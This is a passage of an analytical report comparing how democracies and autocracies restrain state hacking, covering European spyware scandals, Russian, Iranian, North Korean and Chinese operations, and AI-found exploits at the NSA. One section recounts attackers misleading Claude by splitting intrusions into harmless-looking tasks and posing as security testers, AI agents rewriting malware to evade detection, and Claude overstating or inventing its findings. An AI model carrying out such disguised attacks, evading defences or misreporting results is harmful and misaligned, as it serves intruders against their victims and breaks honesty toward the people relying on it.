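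The two officials may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. Under Obama's directive, operations likely to cause significant property damage or serious trouble with other governments also needed the president's approval, even when police agencies ran them. Under the new memorandum, the two officials could approve the destruction of servers in a friendly country. The memorandum does require a company that goes beyond what the officials approved to stop and report it, and it lets the departments make the company put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

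Officials must also assume that a foreign gang is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Some Russian and North Korean criminals work closely with their states, so a company could easily end up attacking a state's hackers under rules meant for independent criminals. The public text doesn't mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process either, so it is unclear whether the board would ever review flaws that these companies find. The programme also puts more private firms in charge of attack tools, which creates an obvious risk of more thefts like those at Trenchant.

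### Spyware in four European democracies

Commercial spyware lets a government hack without any skill of its own. The seller supplies the exploits, and the customer, normally a police force or an intelligence service, chooses whose phone to break into. The customer can then read the phone's messages, see its photographs, track its location and use it as a hidden microphone.

In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, on Krzysztof Brejza's phone while he was running the 2019 election campaign of Poland's main opposition party. The governing party lost power in 2023, and the new justice minister reported that Polish services had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of them were probably ordinary criminal suspects. In November 2025 parliament lifted the immunity of Zbigniew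 Ziobro, a former justice minister. Prosecutors accuse him of several offences, including paying for Pegasus from a fund meant for crime victims.

Nikos Androulakis was a member of the European Parliament who had become leader of a Greek opposition party. Technicians at the parliament checked his phone and found that someone had tried to infect it with spyware called Predator. It then emerged that Greece's intelligence service had tapped his phone by ordinary means. The head of the service and the prime minister's chief aide resigned in August 2022. The government admitted the wiretap and denied ever using Predator. In 2024 a senior prosecutor cleared the state's agencies, leaving four private businesspeople to face minor charges.

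Spain's case shows the limits of judicial approval. Citizen Lab reported in April 2022 that at least 65 people connected with Catalonia's independence movement had been targets of spyware. The head of the Spanish intelligence service told a closed parliamentary committee that judges had authorised the surveillance of 18 of them, but nobody has officially explained the other cases. The government dismissed her in May.

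Italy's scandal began in January 2025, when WhatsApp warned some 90 users in various countries that spyware made by another Israeli company, Paragon, had attacked their phones. They included a newspaper editor and people who rescue migrants at sea. Parliament's intelligence committee found that Italy's intelligence services had lawfully spied on the rescuers, but found no evidence that they had hacked the editor. Paragon ended its contracts with Italy, saying that the government had turned down its offer to help find out whether they had.

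In all four countries, groups outside the security services and their supervisors found the infections: Citizen Lab, a messaging company and the European Parliament's technicians. Courts and legislatures acted only afterwards. Poland, where voters changed the government, went furthest in its response. The European Parliament held its own inquiry and recommended strict conditions on spyware in 2023, but the EU has not made them law.

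American officials were more cautious at first. The FBI bought Pegasus to test it and decided in 2021 not to use it in investigations. In 2023 President Biden barred agencies from using commercial spyware that put national security at risk or that foreign governments had used to abuse human rights. In 2025 the Trump administration revived a contract between its immigration enforcement agency and Paragon.

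### Scores for targets and damage

| Conduct | Choice of targets | Limits on damage |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Good: a plant where the UN had told Iran to stop enriching uranium | Mixed: precise sabotage, uncontrolled spread |
| Hacking of Merkel's phone and Belgacom | Poor: a friendly leader and an ally's telecoms engineers | Good: no known sabotage |
| Operations against Islamic State, the Internet Research Agency and the Revolutionary Guards | Good: groups engaged in violence or election interference | Good: small and mostly temporary effects |
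| Reported access to Russia's power grid | Poor: a civilian system | Good so far: no reported use |
| Blackout in Caracas | Mixed: a civilian grid that also served air defences | Mixed: mostly short outages, but alongside wrecked substations |
| Attacks on Iran that experts attribute to Israel | Mostly poor: fuel stations, a port and a bank | Mixed: advance warnings, but lost money and data |
| Spyware in Europe | Poor: journalists, activists and politicians among the targets | Good for devices, poor for the people spied on |

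These scores are judgements based on the operations that became public. Democracies score better on limiting damage than on choosing targets. Officials worry about code that spreads or kills because the consequences are visible and may reach their own country. Secretly hacking an ally's phone company or an opponent's phone carries no such risk unless somebody discovers it, and democratic governments have been least restrained in operations of this kind.

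## Have autocracies used theirs with less restraint?

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut the power at three Ukrainian electricity distributors. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for North American power companies. It was the first blackout that investigators confirmed hackers had caused. Engineers restored power within hours. A second attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

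### Destruction by Russia and Iran

The attacks in Ukraine were part of an effort by Russian military intelligence, the GRU, to destabilise the country, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The Americans in Caracas, by contrast, were clearing the way for aircraft. The six officers have not stood trial, so the charges remain accusations, but they name individuals and list what each one built, which is about as specific as public attribution gets. In October 2022, according to the security company Mandiant, the same unit caused another outage in Ukraine while Russian missiles were hitting the grid.

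NotPetya, in June 2017, did far more harm. The GRU planted it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread from there by itself, partly through the NSA's stolen exploit. It scrambled the files on each computer and demanded a ransom, although paying could not bring the files back. According to the indictment, three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania health company with two hospitals, lost the systems it used for surgery, radiology and cardiology for about a week. Stuxnet also spread far beyond its target, but it checked each machine and sabotaged only the equipment it was designed to attack, while NotPetya had no comparable check.

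Russia attacked the satellite company Viasat hours before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The target had an obvious military purpose, since the attack disabled modems that the Ukrainian armed forces used. But it also disabled tens of thousands of terminals in other countries, according to *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* by Blinken (2022), then US secretary of state. The Record reported that some 5,800 German wind turbines could no longer be controlled remotely and that Viasat shipped about 30,000 replacement routers. The turbines' monitoring stayed offline for several weeks, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre. American officials had dropped their plan to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts because they feared this sort of spillover, whereas Russia either did not foresee it or accepted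 it.

SC Media noted that May that Viasat was the war's only destructive attack with wide effects outside Ukraine. That changed on 29 December 2025, when hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly 500,000 people. The attack came during severe winter weather and disrupted communications, but electricity and heat kept flowing (Paganini, 2026, *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*). In August, Poland's national response team, CERT Polska (2026), disclosed that the campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant.

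CERT Polska blamed the attack on a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security company ESET blamed the GRU's unit with medium confidence, according to TechRadar's *Researchers say Russian government hackers were behind attempted Poland power outage*. Both blamed Russia, but different agencies. ESET also found that the attackers had used a program for wiping computers. Defenders stopped it before it did much damage, so the mild outcome is not evidence that the attackers held back.

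Iran has mostly destroyed data. In August 2012 a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, although oil kept flowing. American officials blamed Iran anonymously, and the NSA blamed it in a document that Snowden leaked. The attack may have been retaliation, because someone had wiped computers at Iran's own oil ministry a few months earlier. In 2022 Iranian hackers knocked out many of the Albanian government's online services, apparently because Albania shelters an Iranian opposition group. The FBI published a detailed account of the attack, and Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran.

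In late 2023 hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into Israeli-made controllers at water utilities in several American states to protest against the war in Gaza. They mostly defaced screens, but around 180 households in the west of Ireland, which had nothing to do with the war, lost their water for two days because their local water scheme used the same brand of equipment.

### Theft for money

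North Korea is the only state that outsiders have repeatedly caught robbing banks. In 2016 its hackers tried to move nearly $1 billion out of Bangladesh's central bank and stole $81 million. They have since concentrated on stealing cryptocurrency. In February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea within days. The analysis company Chainalysis put the country's total for that year at just over $2 billion. UN investigators suspected it of 58 thefts between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion, and reported that the money helped to pay for its weapons programme.

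Attribution of cryptocurrency thefts is unusually good because the transactions are public, so analysts can follow stolen coins from one theft to the next. The hackers' methods are also improving. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) found North Korean groups expanding their use of AI, though some had gone much further than others.

In China and Russia, the line between state hackers and thieves is blurred. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Chinese hackers who had broken into more than 100 companies and organisations and stolen from video game companies on the side. One of them had boasted of his connections to China's Ministry of State Security. Russia shelters ransomware gangs that don't attack Russian targets. Neither government appears to depend on the proceeds as North Korea's does.

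### The Exchange break-ins

In January 2021 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Hafnium began using four zero-days to read email on Exchange, Microsoft's mail server for organisations. At first it chose its victims with some care. In the last days of February, with Microsoft about to release a patch, several groups started breaking into every vulnerable server they could find. There were tens of thousands of victims, including small firms and local governments of little intelligence value.

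The intruders also left backdoors on these servers, which other people could use, and criminals soon attacked with ransomware. In April the FBI got a court's permission to delete the backdoors from hundreds of American computers whose owners had not done so. That July the United States said with high confidence that hackers working with China's Ministry of State Security were responsible. The European Union said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory.

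Of all the cases on record, this one best fits the theory that an exploit is worth using widely when it is about to lose its value. The hackers used the flaws only against selected targets for about two months, then stopped being selective within days. AI shortens the time that many flaws stay secret, so more exploits may be used this way unless somebody in charge forbids it.

### Hidden access to utilities

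American agencies and their allies warned in February 2024 that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon was hiding in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had been in some of them for at least five years. The victims held little worth spying on, which was the agencies' main reason for concluding with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied the accusation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly admitted the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva and linked them to American support for Taiwan.

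In October 2026 the United States and six other countries published an advisory on the tools behind another Chinese campaign, Flax Typhoon. According to Greig (2026), in *International coalition seizes tools used by cyber firm behind Flax Typhoon*, the tools came from Integrity Tech, a Beijing company that works for the Ministry of State Security. One tool searched for weak points at a South Carolina power company, Japanese and Polish airports, and Taiwanese gas and electricity companies. Another gave hackers remote access to computers at about 20 Taiwanese universities. American authorities seized several websites that the tools depended on.

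The advisory covers both spying and possible preparation for sabotage. Its known victims of email theft include hospitals, police forces and religious institutions in Southeast Asia. In connection with the advisory, a CISA official said that Chinese hackers were still positioning themselves to disrupt critical services "at a future time of their choosing". But the FBI described widespread scanning and only "in some cases" intrusions, so a company on the list may have been scanned but not breached. The NSA (2026) was also careful about responsibility, writing that Integrity Tech had links to the Chinese government and that some of the hackers using its tools behaved in ways "consistent with" Flax Typhoon.

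### Spying, and spying with AI

Salt Typhoon, a third Chinese campaign, was ordinary espionage on a very large scale. It breached at least nine American telecoms companies and allegedly reached communications from the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance in 2024 (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft*). GCHQ broke into Belgacom for similar reasons, although Britain was spying on an ally and China on its main rival.

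The hackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 targeted technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how they split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told the model that they worked for security companies testing their customers' defences. Copies of Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took.

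People did an estimated 10 to 20% of the work. They chose the targets and approved each escalation, such as moving from looking for a flaw to using it. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. So people still made the decisions that matter for restraint, but each decision covered much more hacking and they spent very little time on it.

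But few of the campaign's attacks succeeded, and Claude often overstated its findings or invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Most of the tools were freely available. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* notes that outside researchers questioned how effective the campaign had been, but expects the techniques to improve with the models. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, based on account activity that outsiders cannot examine. MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues hacking groups, more cautiously describes a "likely China nexus".

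Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator whose activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine, its supporters or the makers of military drones. Its AI agents monitored when security products began detecting its programs, then rewrote the programs until they went undetected. It also tampered with hotel guest Wi-Fi to reach people linked to Ukraine, which exposed every other guest who connected. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from an agency in North Africa.

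The same publication describes Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who used AI to search security products for flaws around the clock. One of their automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. As independent researchers, they would have had no duty under the RMSV to report these flaws to anyone.

By late 2026 state hackers were also using a public tool. A Chinese engineer released the tool, Artex, in the summer as a defensive product, and hackers adapted it. It sends AI agents to try known, unpatched flaws against a target in quick succession. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US officials now think hackers tied to China most likely used it to breach systems at the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. It is unclear how much the hackers got. China routinely denies such accusations,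 according to *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (AsiaOne, 2026).

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists Salt Typhoon among the tool's users, along with several other Chinese and North Korean groups. Artex does not try to hide by default, so its users give up stealth for speed. Criminals also use it, so finding it in a network is weak evidence of who put it there.

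### Operations that held back

Most Chinese hacking, and much Russian hacking, is spying that leaves the victim's systems working. In 2020 Russian foreign intelligence hid a back door in an update from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers went further into only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and they removed or ignored the back door elsewhere. Being selective helped them stay hidden, but it also spared the other customers. American officials have sometimes accepted such operations as fair play. After China stole the personnel records of some 21 million people from the US government, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said in 2015 that one had to "kind of salute the Chinese".

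Nobody has reported that China's Volt Typhoon hackers have switched anything off. Russian hackers also got into American energy companies around 2017 and did not disrupt them. This is weak evidence of restraint, because such access is meant for a war that hasn't happened. But both countries have had years to use it during lesser disputes, such as those over sanctions or arms sales, and they seem not to have.

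| Conduct | Choice of targets | Limits on damage | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Ukraine's power grid | Poor: civilian supply | Mixed: outages lasting hours | Strong: named officers charged |
| NotPetya | Poor: any business connected to Ukraine | Poor: uncontrolled spread, lasting losses | Strong: named officers charged |
| Viasat | Mixed: a network that soldiers and civilians shared | Poor: modems disabled across Europe | Strong: several governments |
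| Iran's destructive attacks | Poor: an oil company, public services, water | Mostly poor: wiped computers | Strong for Albania, weaker for Saudi Aramco |
| North Korea's thefts | Poor: banks and savers | Mixed: systems survive, money doesn't | Strong: public transaction records |
| Exchange | Poor once the patch was near | Poor: entrances left open to criminals | Fairly strong |
| Volt Typhoon | Poor: civilian utilities | Good so far: no reported disruption | Fairly strong |
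| Salt Typhoon | Mixed: a rival's leaders, through companies that serve the public | Good: no known sabotage | Fairly strong |

These scores are judgements on the same scale as those for democracies. The worst operations here are clearly worse than any in the democracies' table, but those in the bottom two rows look much like American and British operations.

### Three ways of counting

The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute Data, by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and colleagues, covers pairs of rival states, such as India and Pakistan. For each pair, researchers search news, government statements and security companies' reports for operations by one state against the other, and record the purpose and severity of each. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, of which 148 were espionage, 89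 were disruption and 35 were meant to damage or destroy something.

*Cyber Strategy* (2018), by the same scholars, associates Russia mainly with disruption, China with espionage and the United States with sophisticated operations that degrade an opponent's systems. This pattern fits poorly with a simple account of democratic restraint. The method also misses the kind of conduct on which democracies have the worst record. It covers only rival states, so it excludes Britain's hacking of Belgacom in Belgium and any government's hacking of its own opposition.

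The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, run by a group of European universities and research institutes, collects public reports of cyberattacks with a political dimension, including those on governments and critical infrastructure. It also records who blamed whom and on what basis. It linked roughly 12% of the incidents from 2000 to 2023 to attackers from China, another 12% to Russia, and about 5% each to Iran and North Korea. The United States accounted for a few per cent at most, and about 45% of incidents had no known country of origin. These figures include attacks by independent hackers as well as governments. The Council on Foreign Relations keeps a tracker that covers only suspected state operations since 2005, and it attributes 77% of them to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

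Google counts the zero-days that attackers have used each year. Its analysts combine their own discoveries with those that other companies publish, and attribute a zero-day to a type of user only where they have evidence. For 2024 they counted 75 and could attribute 34. Customers of commercial spyware vendors accounted for eight, and China and North Korea for five each. For 2025 they counted 90 and attributed 42. Spyware customers accounted for about 18 of those, or 43%, including some that were only likely attributions. That was more than the total for all state espionage groups, which included about ten for Chinese groups.

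The largest known group of zero-day users in 2025 was the clients of companies based largely in democracies, such as Israel and Italy, rather than a hostile state. These clients include both democratic and autocratic governments, but the count can't be split between them because the vendors keep their customer lists secret.

### How far to trust the counts

Western companies and governments make most of the public accusations of state hacking, and they are better placed and more willing to expose their rivals than their own side. The Russian company Kaspersky has exposed operations that most experts link to the NSA, and Chinese agencies have accused the NSA of hacking a university and the country's national time service. These accusations get less attention abroad and usually come with less evidence. In 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that a set of exploits Google had shut down belonged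 to a Western government's counterterrorism operation. Google had published the technical details without naming the government.

Companies also write about the threats that paying customers care about. Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay examined 629 commercial threat reports and found that only 82 discussed attacks on activists, journalists or other parts of civil society. Such attacks are common among autocracies and the most embarrassing kind for democracies, so leaving them out hides misconduct by both. AI companies' reports have a different gap. Anthropic can see a Chinese group misusing Claude, but an American agency that runs a model on its own classified network, with permission, would never appear in a report on misuse.

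Democracies' operations may also be stealthier, in which case many could be among the 45% of incidents in the European repository that nobody has traced to a country. The four autocracies together account for about 34%, so the ranking would reverse if democracies were behind most of the untraced incidents. Nobody has shown that they were, and criminals and independent activists are more likely to be responsible for many of them. But with so many incidents untraced, the totals aren't enough to determine who hacks more.

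Reporting bias matters much less for destructive attacks than for spying, which can go unnoticed for years. People notice 30,000 wiped computers or a city without electricity. If a democracy had released something like NotPetya and escaped blame, there would still be thousands of victims of an unattributed attack, and nobody has found any. The exception is sabotage that looks like mechanical failure, such as Stuxnet, which fooled Iranian engineers for months.

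### Comparing similar states

Differences in restraint may reflect a state's power and conflicts as well as its regime type. Russia is at war, North Korea is under heavy sanctions, and Iran faces enemies with much stronger air forces. Four autocracies dominate the record, too few to separate the effect of autocracy from everything else about them. The closest to a fair test is to compare each with a democratic opponent in the same conflict.

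Iran has attacked civilian services and Israel apparently has too, so even a democracy may do this in a bitter enough conflict. The hackers that experts link to Israel at least claim to have taken precautions, while Iran's hackers have no record of anything similar.

Ukraine has also attacked civilian targets in Russia. Its military intelligence service claimed in 2023 to have wiped the Russian tax authority's servers, and in 2025 pro-Ukrainian hackers forced the airline Aeroflot to cancel dozens of flights. Ukraine is much weaker than Russia and had been invaded, so its attacks support the idea that war explains part of Russia's conduct. But neither attack is known to have spread to other countries, as NotPetya and the Viasat attack did. NotPetya came years before the full-scale invasion, when Russia was in far less danger.

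South Korea spies on the North, but nobody has accused it of stealing from banks. Sanctions give North Korea a strong motive to steal that democracies have lacked, so its thefts may be due as much to poverty and isolation as to dictatorship. The thefts are still a real difference in conduct, and the largest one by amount of money stolen.

The United States and China are the most closely matched in power and skill, and their records are the most similar. Both spy on a huge scale, break into telecoms companies and reportedly keep access to each other's civilian infrastructure. In 2014 American prosecutors also charged five Chinese officers with stealing trade secrets for Chinese companies. American officials say their own agencies don't do this, though Snowden's files showed the NSA spying on Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company. The Microsoft Exchange hack is the clearest contrast, because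 no known American operation has broken into tens of thousands of organisations and left them open to criminals.

The differences in indiscriminate damage and theft for profit therefore hold up fairly well under the tests for bias and conflict, but those in the amount of spying, pre-positioning and zero-days used do not. Russia and North Korea account for most of the differences that hold up, while the state competing with the United States for the lead in AI is China, whose worst known act is the Exchange campaign. That weakens the case that a Chinese lead would bring more attacks like NotPetya, at least by China itself.

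Other states could still use what China builds. Artex came out in July 2026, and by November Microsoft had found North Korean groups using it. Its author withdrew the code in October, but copies still circulate. Russian and Chinese spies have used American models too, but Anthropic could close their accounts when it caught them. Nobody can cut off North Korean hackers that way if they run a published Chinese model on their own machines.

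## Do states hold back when they are ahead?

The case for winning the AI race depends on a democracy holding back even when it is far ahead of its rivals. The United States has been that far ahead at least three times. It alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, it led the world in code-breaking for decades, and from roughly 2005 to 2013 it probably had the best hackers. Since April 2026 it has also led in finding exploits with AI, though only by months.

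### The atomic monopoly

In August 1945 American atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, most of them civilians. The United States did not use another, although it remained the only country with the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

The United States had opportunities to take advantage of its atomic monopoly. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but none had been modified to carry atomic bombs. In July he kept the bombs with a civilian commission and refused to hand them over to the armed forces, telling advisers that "this isn't a military weapon". He also resisted calls to attack the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb.

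Truman's reluctance seems to have been sincere, but he also had little to attack with. In mid-1947 the United States had 13 bombs, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that dropping the planned 133 bombs on Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and still not bring surrender. The restraint didn't depend on the lead, since later presidents had thousands of bombs and faced a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and they didn't use theirs either.

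In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, but it meant to keep its bombs until inspections were working, and the Soviet Union refused. That year Congress also stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The American monopoly still ended sooner than the CIA expected. In July 1949 the agency thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month, with help from spies inside the American programme.

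A government cannot drop an atomic bomb in secret, but an exploit can work for years without anyone noticing. Truman's record is therefore a fair guide to whether a leading state would launch a cyberattack that kills thousands, but it is of little use for predicting whether that state would break into a foreign telephone company.

### Code-breaking and Dual EC

The NSA's lead in code-breaking is a closer parallel, because it consisted of secret knowledge about encryption that Americans also relied on. In the 1970s IBM designed an encryption method, later called the Data Encryption Standard, that the government wanted businesses to use. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the method against clever attacks but also pushed for a shorter key, which is easier to find by trying every possibility. The NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and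 the two settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key was 256 times easier to find this way than a 64-bit one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

So the agency used its lead for both purposes in a single design. It protected Americans from everyone with less computing power than itself.

In the 1990s US officials tried openly to restrict strong encryption and to get phone makers to install a chip that would let the government listen in. Industry and many members of Congress objected, and the government largely gave up. Snowden's files show that the NSA then pursued similar aims in secret, spending about $250 million a year on a programme that tried to influence the design of commercial products. The Intercept (2016) published a passage that The New York Times had at first withheld. The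 passage refers to "the two leading encryption chips" but does not prove which ones the agency had got into.

The best-known case is Dual EC, a method of generating the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. An eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. NIST, the US standards agency, approved Dual EC in 2006, and the NSA had largely written it. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, showed that whoever chose the method's two fixed constants could have kept a secret number relating them. Someone with that number could predict all of the generator's later output after seeing a few dozen bytes. Nobody else could feasibly calculate the secret number from the constants.

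Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse the NSA of doing this. In September 2013, The New York Times reported that leaked memos appeared to confirm that it had, and NIST told people to stop using the method. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

In theory, Dual EC was the ideal "nobody but us" weakness, because only the holder of the secret number could use it. But the network equipment company Juniper had put the method in its firewalls with its own constant, and in 2012 an intruder replaced that constant with another. Juniper didn't find the change until December 2015, and until then the intruder could have read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had pressed Juniper to include Dual EC and that investigators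 blamed Chinese hackers for the swap. Schneier had warned in 2016 that judging a flaw safe from everyone else was "prone to both hubris and optimism".

American officials appear to have respected the encryption their own government depended on, but they respected foreigners' encryption much less. When the Data Encryption Standard became outdated, NIST ran an open international competition to replace it, which two Belgians won. In 2003 the NSA approved their method even for top-secret files, and no one has publicly found a practical way to break it. But The Washington Post reported in 2020 that the CIA had secretly co-owned, and later fully owned, Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 countries, including some allies.

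### The hacking lead

Between 2005 and 2013 NSA staff opened parcels of American-made network equipment on their way to foreign customers, added hidden access and sent the parcels on. They also broke into the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese network equipment company. According to The New York Times and Der Spiegel, reporting from Snowden's files, the agency wanted to find out whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military and to be able to get into Huawei equipment in other countries, including friendly ones.

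However, Stuxnet is the only American operation of those years known to have wrecked equipment. The stockpile may also have been small, if Healey's estimate of dozens of flaws was right. But an agency that had to find and build each exploit by hand may have kept only dozens because it could not use many more, a limit that cheap AI searches remove.

America's lead did not deter weaker states. From late 2011 to mid-2013 Iranian hackers repeatedly flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, and in 2016 American prosecutors charged seven men over attacks on 46 organisations, most of them financial. According to a 2013 NSA document published by The Intercept, Iran had learned from attacks on its own systems. A Chinese businessman later pleaded guilty to helping military hackers steal data about American military aircraft, in a scheme that began in 2008. Iran and China could do this without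 matching the NSA's abilities, because they only had to find American companies with poor defences.

This is the nearest precedent for AI-found exploits because it involves the same agency, the same kind of tool and some of the same rules. But the public knew almost nothing about the hacking lead until Snowden's leak, so nobody outside the government could object while it lasted. Anthropic, by contrast, announced Mythos Preview publicly on the day it began giving others access to it.

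### Mythos at the NSA

Two sources told Axios' *Scoop* in the spring that the NSA had received Mythos Preview, while the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The sources did not know what the NSA was doing with the model. Most other organisations with access were using it to look for flaws in their own systems.

On 4 June the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the arrangement, reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive work. Paganini (2026) writes in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* that, according to the newspaper, Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency and the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and adapted the model.

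The claim grew firmer as other outlets repeated it. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* mentions operations against China and Iran, but the text says only that Mythos "could" be used to break into networks there. A short Semafor item left out the doubt about live operations. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* more usefully reports that the NSA began with its own systems, moved on to testing for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and then started to explore offensive uses.

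If that sequence is right, the NSA went from defending itself to planning attacks in about two months. That fits Anthropic's prediction that a government would deploy such a skill within weeks, and it supports the premise that the leading country's government gets the tools early. It also shows how similar the work of defense and attack is, since a scan of Microsoft's software produces the same list of flaws whether the agency means to send it to Microsoft or keep it. Nobody has published what happened to that list.

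Later that month the White House restricted access to a newer model, and parts of the agency lost access, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). So officials could cut off the country's own hackers, but nothing public suggests that they did so because of how the hackers were using the model.

In July the NSA gave its hacking unit back its old name, Tailored Access Operations. A reorganisation in 2016 had split the people who write the agency's tools from those who use them. Matishak (2026), in *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*, reports that the new leadership reunited them and planned to give the unit its own building. Former employees expected this to make operations faster, especially with AI. The unit helped to build Stuxnet, but it has a poor record of keeping its material secure. The tools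 leaked by the Shadow Brokers came from the unit, and Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked there, went to prison for keeping a huge amount of classified material at home, though investigators found no proof that he had shared any of it.

A faster hacking unit isn't necessarily a less restrained one. It does mean less time for anyone else to object.

### Using the lead for defence

The government has also used its early access to find flaws in order to fix them. Testing with Mythos found vulnerabilities in secret American government systems and software, according to *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The government has good reason to do this defensive work because the fixes protect its own agencies.

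Measures that help outsiders are better evidence of restraint. Executive Order 14409 and a government clearinghouse called Gold Eagle were both meant to strengthen defences, but officials later narrowed the clearinghouse. In June, President Trump also signed an order to speed up the move to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break. Neither a clearinghouse nor an order on encryption addresses a flaw that an agency has decided to keep, because others cannot act on the flaw until the agency hands it over.

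### Must agencies submit flaws they find with AI?

No rule written for AI-found flaws seems to be public. In principle the American equities process doesn't need one, because its 2017 charter covers any flaw that is new and not publicly known, whether a person or a model found it. An NSA analyst who finds a flaw with Mythos should therefore submit it as usual.

The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process was designed for slower searches. After one agency submits a flaw, the others have five business days just to say whether they have a stake in it. An analyst with a strong model could find a flaw on Monday, have an exploit on Tuesday and be finished with the target by Friday, before the other agencies had to respond, and no known rule makes the analyst wait.

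Healey and Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the US government must change how it decides which flaws to keep, because AI will find so many. Their agreement carries some weight, because Daniel once ran that process from the White House and Healey is one of the outsiders who has studied it most closely. They also recall that the NSA's own hackers thought some of the flaws they found were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the maker. This restraint did not come from any published rule. Whether it survives depends on someone reading each finding, and a person who receives thousands of them from a model will not read most.

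The exemption for flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement could also matter more. A company might sell the government an AI service on terms that keep its findings confidential, and everything the service found would then be exempt from review. A company that sells exploits would want such terms, though Anthropic has little reason to, since it gave the model to software makers to get flaws fixed.

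### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

A supplier could also restrain an agency. Anthropic tried to restrain the Pentagon, though not over hacking. In contract talks early in 2026, it wanted to rule out the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios. The talks broke down, and in February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to cut it off and make the Pentagon's vendors do the same. TechRepublic reports that Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and that the Pentagon then signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

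Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California held that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

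The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither controls a company's usage policy. An army that depends on a supplier's software also needs to know that the supplier won't withdraw it during an operation. People who trust democratic institutions to restrain the state should perhaps want those institutions, rather than a company executive, to set the limits.

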